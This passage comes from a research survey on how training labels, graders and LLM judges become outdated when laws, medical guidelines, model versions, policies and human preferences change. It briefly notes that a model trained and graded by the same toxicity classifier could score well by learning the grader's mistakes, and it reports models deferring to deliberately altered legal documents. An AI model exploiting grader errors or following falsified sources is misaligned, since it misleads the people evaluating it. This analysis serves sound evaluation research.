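A judge could catch every fault by objecting to any old document. Date controls expose this, because they pair the same old citation with an earlier date, for which it is correct. Subtracting the number of date controls that a judge wrongly flags from the number of faults it catches gives a fairer score:

$$D = \frac{\text{faults caught} - \text{date controls flagged}}{48}$$

In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults from the texts, about as many as the best judges, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, for a score of −2%. Gemini caught 43 faults in the main test and flagged no date controls, for a score of 90%. A developer who used Qwen as the judge in training would have withheld reward from nearly every correct answer about the past.

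Shah and colleagues could detect Qwen's false alarms only because they had included date controls. Adding just two worked examples to the prompt, one of which showed a correct answer passing, reduced the false alarms on those controls from 43 to 5.

### Judging the answers of newer models

Many developers train a small model to judge answers. It learns from the answers of existing models, so it may be less accurate on answers from later models, even if no label has expired.

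In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this shelf life using mathematics problems. They collected answers from four weak models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five strong ones, which solved 42% to 50%. The weak models stand in for older models and the strong ones for newer models, but only roughly, since two of the strong models came out a month before one of the weak ones.

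Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges, using three training methods. They trained each of the nine combinations once on weak answers, giving a judge $J_w$, and once on strong answers, giving a judge $J_s$. Each judge saw a right answer and a wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one. $A_w$ and $A_s$ are a judge's accuracy on new weak and new strong answers. The last column gives the range over the nine combinations, in percentage points.

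| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | $A_s(J_w)-A_w(J_w)$ | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Advantage of refreshing | $A_s(J_s)-A_s(J_w)$ | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Backward compatibility | $A_w(J_s)-A_w(J_w)$ | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Compatibility shift | $A_w(J_s)-A_s(J_s)$ | −3.4 to +1.9 |

All nine judges trained on weak answers were less accurate on strong ones. A mismatch between the training answers and the test answers explains this better than strong answers being harder to judge, because eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers did better on strong answers than on weak ones (last row).

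Training a judge on newer answers always made it better at judging newer answers, and made it little worse at judging older ones. Developers can therefore usually keep using an updated judge on an older model's output. Results were similar on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on weak answers and trained them further on strong ones. On strong answers, two of the three then came within a point of judges trained only on strong answers, while the third was still 3.3 points behind.

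New questions reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points. A judge may therefore be less reliable when new questions replace expired ones.

### A toxicity grader that changed without notice

Developers who train their own judge control when it changes. Many researchers have instead relied on Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter the models' training text in 29.

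Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective, its toxicity classifier, from time to time without letting users choose a version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts used to test whether a model will produce toxic text. Perspective had scored 21,744 of the prompts as toxic by September 2020. When it scored the same set again in February 2023, it rated 11,676 as toxic, 46% fewer.

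Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard that had been running for less than six months. The share of outputs that counted as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. They found that results from other recent papers had changed too. For one method of reducing toxicity, published a few months earlier, the measured toxicity of the worst outputs fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained such a large change.

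It is unclear how many of the old scores had expired. Slurs and coded language change, so some scores may have been right in 2020 and wrong by 2023. Others were probably wrong from the start. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. If retraining corrects such an error, the new score is better, but researchers still can't compare it with the old one.

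Using one grader for several jobs makes its errors harder to notice. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data and then to grade the models trained on that data. A model that had learned the grader's mistakes would score well.

Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that the service will end on 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study them. The archive can't be used to grade new outputs, so once the service ends, nobody will be able to add a model to an old leaderboard and score it the same way as the others.

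Moving to another company's service can recreate the problem. OpenAI's free moderation tool is called `omni-moderation-latest`, and OpenAI can change the model behind that name, just as SWE-bench's maintainers can replace a container image tagged "latest".

### When a new version replaces the judge

Language models used as judges change even more often than Perspective did. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had different model versions review the same papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The share of papers rated 3 or 4 out of 4, which counts as leaning towards acceptance, fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 and by 53 from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

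In another test, Guo told the judges that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and asked them to rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 still gave 92% of the papers an accept rating, while Opus 5.5 gave one to 12%. Random variation can't explain the gap, because running the same version twice changed the verdict on at most five of about 24 papers. If a developer had rewarded every paper rated 3 or higher, switching from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 would have meant going from rewarding nearly all papers to rewarding very few.

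The versions agreed much more on which papers were stronger. On a separate group of 57 papers, the rankings from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73. We don't yet know which version's ratings are closer to the conference's decisions. Guo has registered tests to run when the decisions come out on 16 December 2026.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate three ways in which a new version can differ. Their model of a judge's score for an item $x$ is

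$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\big)$$

where $z(x)$ is a list of the item's qualities, such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ is the weight that version $v$ gives each one, and $b_v$ is how generous it is overall. The function $g_v$ turns the total into a score. Each kind of change has a different effect on training with GRPO.

| What changes | Effect on scores | Likely effect under GRPO | Remedy |
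|---|---|---|---|
| $b_v$ | All move in the same direction | Small, unless a pass mark turns scores into 0 or 1 | Adjust the scale |
| $w_v$ | Some items swap places | Rewards different attempts | Score old items again |
| $g_v$ | Most items get the same score | Leaves little to learn from | Don't use the new judge |

Zhang and Yang found an extreme case of the last kind. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. If attempts at a task received scores in the same proportions, all 16 attempts in a group would get that score about $0.93^{16}$, or 31%, of the time. The model still wrote a specific critique of each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, but its final score was no longer useful. Rewording the prompt partly fixed the score, and the model didn't have this problem when it reviewed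 code.

New versions of a judge model are not always stricter or more accurate. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax's models and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

A later training cutoff doesn't seem to explain these shifts. Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, and the difference between the old and new versions' scores hardly changed. So giving an older judge recent facts may correct its knowledge without making it score like the newer one.

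Companies also withdraw old model versions, which can force a change of judge partway through a project. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that they may do this without notice and recommends validating judges repeatedly. Sunkavalli (2026) lost a judge partway through *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of 12 models that graded school essays. Each judge graded the same 12 test essays at intervals so that any change would show. Between the Portuguese and English essays, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable because its provider had classed it as a legacy model. All 12 test requests failed, and the study has no English results for that judge.

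A withdrawn judge is easy to notice because it returns an error. To detect changes in scoring, Sunkavalli compared the scores that old and new versions of a judge gave the same essays. All five version changes shifted the average score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

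## What happens when laws, medical guidelines or company policies change?

A change to a written rule usually has a date, so a developer who knows which rule a label depends on can work out when the label expired. Deciding which version to grade against is harder. The newest law can give the wrong answer, because an old rule often still governs an old case. For a company's policy on how its AI model should behave, the newest version is usually the right one, but raters and graders may interpret it differently.

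Written rules change often. Just over half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed, and 36% of 78,361 legal answers published in Vietnam cite a law that is no longer in force. In medicine, the verdict changed for a third of the research questions that reviewers had studied more than once.

### A start date that moved

Suppose that in 2025 somebody stored 2 August 2026 as the answer to a question about when the main duties for high-risk systems begin under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. That answer was correct until 27 July 2026, when an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and changed the date.

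The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would need were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A new label of "2 December 2027" would therefore leave out the second group.

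A law has separate dates for adoption (when legislators approve the text), entry into force (when it becomes law) and application (when people have to obey it). The table shows the amendment's progress from adoption to entry into force. The adoption dates come from the Council of the EU (2026), and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* also gives 27 July for the entry into force.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Start of duties under the law that day |
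|---|---|---|
| 16 June | The European Parliament approves the amendment | 2 August 2026 |
| 29 June | The Council, which represents member states, approves it | 2 August 2026 |
| 24 July | The EU publishes it | 2 August 2026 |
| 27 July | It enters into force | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

A developer who changed the label when the Council voted would have been four weeks early. A model that answered "December 2027" during those weeks would have misstated the current law, even though that date later became correct.

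Parts of one law can also start to apply on different dates. The Omnibus has been in force since July, but its ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent began to apply only on 2 December 2026. Either date could answer a question about when the ban "took effect".

The original label stated the law correctly until the amendment entered into force, although the duties never began on the date the label gave. An as-of date in the question, such as 1 July 2026, would have kept the label valid.

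### Old rules for old cases

The definition of expiry has so far used one date, $t$, when somebody gives the answer. Questions about rules need a second date, $d$, when the events in the question happened. Let $V(d,t)$ be the version of the rule that governs events on date $d$, under the law as it stands at $t$. The correct answer is then

$$y^*(x,t)=A\big(x,\,V(d,t)\big)$$

where $A$ applies that version to the question. If the question is about the present, $d$ moves forward with $t$, and the label expires once a new version that changes the answer begins to apply. If $d$ is a fixed day in the past, the label expires only if legislators change the rule for past events too.

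*Asking For An Old Friend* has 312 questions on German statutes and includes many cases with a fixed date. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver on 3 March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful at the time, but police have been able to give such orders themselves since 24 August 2017. A developer who updated the answer to match current law would therefore make a correct label wrong. In another case, an auditor's carelessness in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, the limit at the time, even though the limit is now €1.5 million.

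The AI Act will produce similar cases. A company that first sells a recruitment system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A rival that launches a similar system on or after that date has to comply. A question about whether a system sold in 2028 must comply therefore has no single answer unless it includes the date the system first went on sale. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they first went on sale before the 2027 date.

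*Asking For An Old Friend* also measured how well models apply the right version of a law. Its questions on new law depend on changes made after the models' training cutoff, and its questions on old law depend on a version that has since changed. Models answered from memory, with web search, or with a legal database that showed only the versions in force on the date in the question. The table gives the share of answers with the right outcome.

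| Model | Law needed | From memory | Web search | Dated database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24% | 63% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Old | 37% | 40% | 44% |

Web search helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. With search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on cases from before October 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour current texts.

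A grader that checks only the outcome would miss many errors in legal reasoning. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome from memory on 40% of the 115 questions about new law, but an AI judge found its legal reasoning fully correct on none of the 115. Many of the questions have two possible outcomes, such as lawful and unlawful, so a model that applies the old rule can still be right by luck. Developers who trained on outcome grades alone would reward reasoning from expired law, even if every label were current.

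Which rule applies also depends on more than the date. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who loses a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The 30-day rule is current, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking that the cited rule is still in force would not catch the mistake of answering yes.

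### How often the cited law has changed

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the provisions cited by four groups of Thai courts with the law on 1 September 2026. It counted a decision as changed if any provision the decision cited had changed, and as repealed if at least one had been repealed.

| Court | Decisions | Amended | Repealed | Changed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
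| Supreme Court | 51,566 | 56.1% | 11.0% | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 2,025 | 2.7% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 101,315 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 42.6% |
| Specialised appeal court | 1,744 | 19.3% | 3.9% | 23.3% |

Part of the difference is due to the age of the decisions, as the Supreme Court's go back to 1935 and the specialised court's only to 2016. The Constitutional Court's figure is high because Thailand replaced its constitution in 2007 and again in 2017.

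Amending a law doesn't always change the answer to a legal question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues turned 1,670 court decisions into test questions and gave 13 models the correct section of the law, either as it stood when the court decided or as it stands now. On questions about amended sections, using the current text instead of the older text lowered the average score by 0.25 out of 10. Scores fell by 0.45 on the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, but didn't fall on the 331 where only the wording had changed. A developer who discarded every label based on an amended section would therefore throw away many that are still correct.

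One case involved a rule that later changed. A woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the law did not list siblings as heirs. A later version does list them, and a model that used the later version awarded the sister the money. A grader that compared only section numbers would have accepted the model's citation, since the section has the same number in both versions.

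The team's previous test set better shows how fast new labels expire. They built it on the law of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the current text. One cited the section on the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand's marriage equality act had amended. At that rate, about 11% would be outdated after ten years. Developers of other sets would struggle to make the same check. Of 53 legal test sets that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined, only ten date every question, and none grades a model on which version of the law it used.

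The Vietnamese answers are unusual because their publication dates let readers separate labels that expired from labels that were wrong from the start. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) matched each cited law with the dates it was in force. About 30% of the answers cite a law that was in force when the answer was written but has since been replaced. About 10% cite a law that had already lapsed by publication, and 6% cite one that was not yet in force. The groups overlap because one answer can cite several laws.

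One answer, published on 1 January 2025, explains how much leave a husband gets in 2025 if his wife has a caesarean. It quotes the social insurance law, which a new law replaced on 1 July 2025. The citation is outdated, but the answer may still be correct, because the new law could grant the same leave. Answers that cite a lapsed law could also be correct if they are about events that happened while that law applied.

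Here too, a label's age alone is a poor guide to whether it has expired, because that also depends on when legislators rewrite the law behind it. The share of answers citing a law no longer in force is 59% for 2016, 57% for 2023 and 27% for 2025.

### Giving a model the right text

Models can keep applying an old law after the question supplies a new one. LawShift (Han et al., 2025) tests how models predict court judgments when statutes change. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that leading models fell back on outdated legal concepts from their training data. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) describes the same failure and adds that most legal test sets assume a fixed governing rule.

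Training may help models respect dates. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach this to a legal search agent. In one task, the agent has to recite an article of Chinese law as it stood at a given time, choosing among 13 versions from 2000 to 2025. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the wording matches in the right order, so an outdated version can score too highly. If an amendment changed one figure in a 100-word article, reciting the old version would score about 0.99. The law students who chose the articles looked for large changes in the text, which reduces this risk. *LexKairos* (2026) avoids it because it uses questions about a version's effective date, or whether that version was in force at a particular time.

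Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested what happens when a language model is given incorrect legal documents. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act repeals, extends, corrects or otherwise affects another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% with the right documents. When the researchers altered the documents, for example by changing the dates on which rules took effect, its score fell to 14.0%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the altered documents had led it towards wrong answers.

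Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer to false sources more in law than in medicine, but their figures are less clear. With altered documents, four of the seven models scored lower on the medical questions than on the legal ones. The alterations were also designed to mislead, so they are a harsher test than outdated documents. Still, the result fits the test on replaced internet standards, where judges passed outdated citations because a record didn't list the replacement. A grader that uses a legal database therefore needs the database to contain the right version of the law.

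### Medical verdicts and guidelines

Medical labels often come from systematic reviews, which combine the available studies on a question. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected reviews from 2000 to January 2024 by Cochrane, an international research organisation. They labelled each treatment question as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Reviewers had revisited 1,535 of the questions at least once, and the verdict had changed for 512 (33%) of them.

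The 512 changes affect a much smaller share of the whole set, under 4%, because another 12,122 questions had only one review. The true share of expired labels could be higher, since nobody knows how many of those questions would get the same verdict today.

The most common change was from too little evidence to a definite verdict. In 2011 reviewers said larger studies were needed to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little. "Not enough information" describes what people knew on a certain date, as "unsolved" does in mathematics.

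In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) used survival analysis to estimate how long 100 reviews lasted before new evidence was important enough to justify an update. The median was about five and a half years, but 23% needed updating within two years, and 7% already needed it on the day they were published. An update can change the size of an effect without reversing the conclusion, so a stored yes-or-no answer may still be correct after the review it came from is out of date.

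It is less certain that models have memorized the old verdicts. The eight models that Vladika and colleagues tested gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce it about 33% of the time. The models' explanations are better evidence of memorization, because they often referred to reviews that were many years old.

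Medical guidelines can change in ways that a single verdict doesn't capture, such as by raising a dose or restricting a treatment to certain patients. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 such revisions for *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They gave 14 models each old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then had GPT-5 judge the updated recommendations the models wrote.

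The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully applied only 77.9%. Most of its incomplete answers were still clinically correct, as were 91.6% of its answers overall. The smaller Qwen3-4B recognised 90.8% of the revisions and fully applied 58.5%. It had particular trouble when one recommendation replaced another, recognising 94.5% of those changes but fully applying only 41.1%. Telling it to prioritise the new evidence cut the share of answers that kept outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but didn't significantly increase the share of complete answers.

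If a developer updated labels automatically by having a model rewrite reference answers from new guidelines, even a model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol would leave out or distort something in about one answer in five. The faulty labels would still cite the latest edition and look current. Two clinicians checked 300 answers and found that 144 did not fully apply the revision, and they judged 61 of those clinically wrong.

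### The rules a company sets for its own model

AI companies also write standards, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI announced on 29 October that it had reorganised the document around five values and removed much of the detailed style guidance.

An old label still holds if the new text changes only the wording of the rule behind it, as some Thai amendments did. If the new text reverses the rule, the label now favours the wrong reply.

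Removing a rule has a less obvious effect on labels, because a preference based on the rule may still be right even though the reason for it is gone. Suppose the old guidance discouraged tables in casual conversation, and a rater preferred a plain reply for that reason alone. Without the rule, the better reply depends on what the user wanted. OpenAI could identify the affected labels only if it knew why raters made each choice.

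Company policies also differ from laws in how they apply to the past. Training is meant to shape a model's future behavior, so a developer will normally want to grade a 2025 conversation under today's policy. The developer still needs the old policy to decide whether a model broke the rules that applied at the time.

### Ways to follow a new policy

The most direct response is to collect new labels. Raters read the new policy and compare the replies again, and the developer trains a new reward model on their choices. Raters can judge a whole reply, including qualities the policy doesn't mention. But relabeling is slow and expensive, and raters fill gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions.

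In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI report that, for conversations about self-harm, some raters had favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which was no use to people in other countries. Correcting that kind of mistake would have meant relabelling the data.

Their alternative keeps the rules separate from the preference data. Staff break the policy into short statements about a reply, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgemental towards the user". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of reply $y$ to request $x$. The total reward is

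$$R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the score from a reward model trained for helpfulness, and $w_i$ is the weight of statement $i$. A program chooses the weights so that replies that follow the policy outrank those that don't. On a measure that combines avoiding unsafe replies with avoiding needless refusals, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

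If OpenAI decided that refusals should no longer include an apology, staff could change the desired rankings and refit the weights without asking raters to compare thousands of replies. People would still have to decide which statements represent the policy and how to rank replies that satisfy only some of them. The helpfulness score would also still reflect whatever old preferences went into it. If those preferences favour apologetic replies, the new weights would have to outweigh them.

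A grader can also read the policy each time it gives a verdict. OpenAI released two models that do this in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A developer supplies a written policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content complies. OpenAI intended the models mainly for classifying content, but a training program could use such verdicts as rewards. When the policy changes, the developer only has to replace the text, and every later verdict uses the new version.

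This is the quickest method to update, though each verdict takes more computation than a small classifier would need. OpenAI also cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate on complex risks. The medical results suggest that a grader could also detect that a policy has changed but miss one of its conditions.

| Method | Work after a policy change | Main advantage | What remains open to interpretation |
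|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | Raters compare replies again | People can judge the whole reply | How each rater reads the policy |
| Rule-based rewards | Staff revise statements and weights | Few new human labels | Which statements represent the policy, and how much each counts |
| Policy-reading grader | Staff replace the text | The change takes effect at once | What vague terms mean, and which rule wins in a conflict |

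The best choice depends partly on how the policy is written. A rule about apologies is easier to turn into a statement that a grader can check than a value such as care, one of the five in OpenAI's new Model Spec. Two graders that read the same sentence about care may reward different replies. When broad values replace detailed rules, fewer labels expire when a detail changes, but it is harder to tell whether a particular label has expired.

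## What happens when people's preferences change?

If people change their minds while a developer is collecting preference data, the usual training methods blend the old preferences with the new. When most of the data is old, the model learns to write replies that people no longer want. Giving older data less weight can correct this. In experiments it raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points, but the researchers created the change in preferences by switching from one source of labels to another.

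Hardly anyone has measured how fast real preferences change. In the few studies that asked the same people the same question twice, much of the change was probably noise. Even when people really have changed their minds, a model shouldn't necessarily adopt the newer preference.

### From choices to scores

A record in a preference dataset usually contains a prompt $x$, the reply $a$ that somebody preferred and the reply $a'$ that they rejected. Developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each reply a score $r(x,a)$ and assumes that the probability of choosing $a$ over $a'$ is

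$$p(a \succ a' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A 1-point lead gives a reply a 73% chance of winning, and a 2.2-point lead gives it a 90% chance. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula is only an approximation. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, uses it to rank language models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) checked it against 1.8 million of the site's votes. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, although correcting for this hardly changed the ranking.

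For data collected over several years, the bigger problem is that $r(x,a)$ has no time variable, so it gives a reply the same score regardless of when somebody judges it.

### Why a change of opinion looks like noise

Suppose 90% of raters at first prefer replies that open with a safety warning, but later only 10% do. If half the records come from each period, replies with warnings win 50% of the time overall. The Bradley-Terry model then gives both kinds of reply the same score, just as it would if raters had never cared about warnings.

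If 80% of the records come from the earlier period, replies with warnings win $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of the time. The fitted scores then put them about 1 point ahead, when by today's preferences they should be 2.2 points behind. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

### Giving older choices less weight

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction called Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization (NS-DPO). It extends Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model.

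DPO starts from the same aim as RLVR, a high expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If $\tau$ is the penalty's weight, the best policy $\pi^*$ (the language model, treated as a set of probabilities for each reply) has a known form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,a)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

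$$r(x,a) = \tau \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. For a model with weights $\theta$, that difference is

$$h_\theta(x,a,a') = \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a' \mid x)}$$

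DPO adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the sum of $-\log \sigma(h_\theta)$ over all the recorded pairs, and every pair counts equally.

Son and colleagues add a date. In the Dynamic Bradley-Terry model, the score depends on the time step $t$ at which somebody made the choice:

$$p(a \succ a' \mid x,t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,a',t)\big)$$

The developer wants the scores for the present step, $T$, but all the choices come from earlier steps. NS-DPO doesn't try to reconstruct how the scores moved. It fits the present scores to all the choices and reduces the influence of the older ones:

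$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,a_i,a_i')\big), \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

A pair from the latest step, $T-1$, has a weight of 1. An older pair still pushes the model in the same direction, but less strongly. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method reduces to DPO.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a pair whose exponent is 20 has a weight of $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. The weight halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.95 \approx 13.5$ steps, so if each step is a month, a choice loses half its influence in just over a year.

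The table shows what this does to a dataset spread evenly over 100 steps if everyone's preferences change at once.

| Step at which preferences change | New choices as a share of the data | New choices as a share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

Even in the last row, the new preference outweighs the old one. Under DPO, the old preference would outweigh it by four to one.

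A simpler method is to drop every pair older than some cutoff. Son and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which preferences had been stable for the last third of the period. The method eventually did as well as NS-DPO when it kept only the pairs from that stable stretch, but it did worse when it also kept much older pairs.

### How much drift the theory allows

Old choices are useful only if past preferences bear some relation to present ones. The proof that NS-DPO works therefore needs a limit on the total drift:

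$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t \rVert_2 \le B_T$$

Here $\theta^*_t$ is the weights of the best model of people's preferences at step $t$, and $B_T$ is the most that those weights may move in total. They can move that far in one jump or through many small changes.

The proof sets $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. The gap between the trained model's expected reward and the best possible is then at most proportional to $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of recorded pairs. For a given amount of drift, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. When preferences are fixed, the standard bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much.

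The artificial data make it possible to calculate $\gamma$. The "model" had eight weights, which turned gradually from (1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0) to (0,1,0,1,0,1,0,1), a total distance of about 3.14. With $T = 101$, the formula gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94. Accuracy stayed above 80% for every $\gamma$ tested from 0.5 to 0.97, so the choice did not matter much.

A company with real preference data couldn't do this calculation, because it wouldn't know $B_T$. The proof also covers only simple models, which score each reply as a weighted sum of fixed features, and it requires some data from every time step.

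### Experiments with constructed drift

Son and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-2-7B-chat, on three datasets. They measured how often it ranked unseen pairs of replies in the same order as the newest labels, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Source of old labels | Source of new labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA (opinion surveys) | US respondents | German, Japanese or Brazilian respondents | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO about 55% |
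| UltraFeedback (general requests) | A reward model, PairRM | Another reward model, ArmoRM | NS-DPO up to about 20 points ahead |
| Helpful and Harmless (risky requests) | ArmoRM's helpfulness score | ArmoRM's safety score | NS-DPO over 10 points ahead when the change was gradual |

For the survey data, the first 33 steps used American preferences, the last 33 used the other country's, and the steps in between used a mixture. The researchers kept only pairs on which the two countries clearly differed. Adding the time step of each choice to the prompt did not help much.

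For UltraFeedback, Son and colleagues varied when preferences changed and how many training labels the change affected, from 50% to 100%. NS-DPO had the largest advantage over DPO when nearly all the preferences reversed shortly before the present. They report that DPO did about as well when 70% or fewer of the preferences changed. Since 70% is a very large change of opinion, NS-DPO may make little difference when preferences drift by ordinary amounts. It also didn't reduce performance on a version of UltraFeedback with no drift.

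The Helpful and Harmless test gave NS-DPO an advantage that a developer wouldn't have, because Son and colleagues chose $\gamma$ with a formula that uses the date of the change. A developer who knew that date could leave out the older choices or have people judge them again.

The main limitation is that the researchers constructed all of the drift. They switched between the preferences of Americans and Germans, or between those of two programs, PairRM and ArmoRM, so no individual in these experiments changed their mind. The test labels also came from the newest source, so the latest preference was correct by definition.

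### How much do real preferences drift?

There are few measurements of how people's preferences change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the most widely used preference datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person, and often don't record when each rating was made.

The most direct evidence comes from Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and were least consistent when the comparison involved many trade-offs.

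If a person's preferences drift, their answers should become less alike as the time between them grows. Inconsistency alone doesn't show drift, because a person who often wavers will give different answers even within an hour. Keswani and colleagues tested for drift by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between the models fell as the gap between sessions grew, but only slightly, with a correlation of −0.12.

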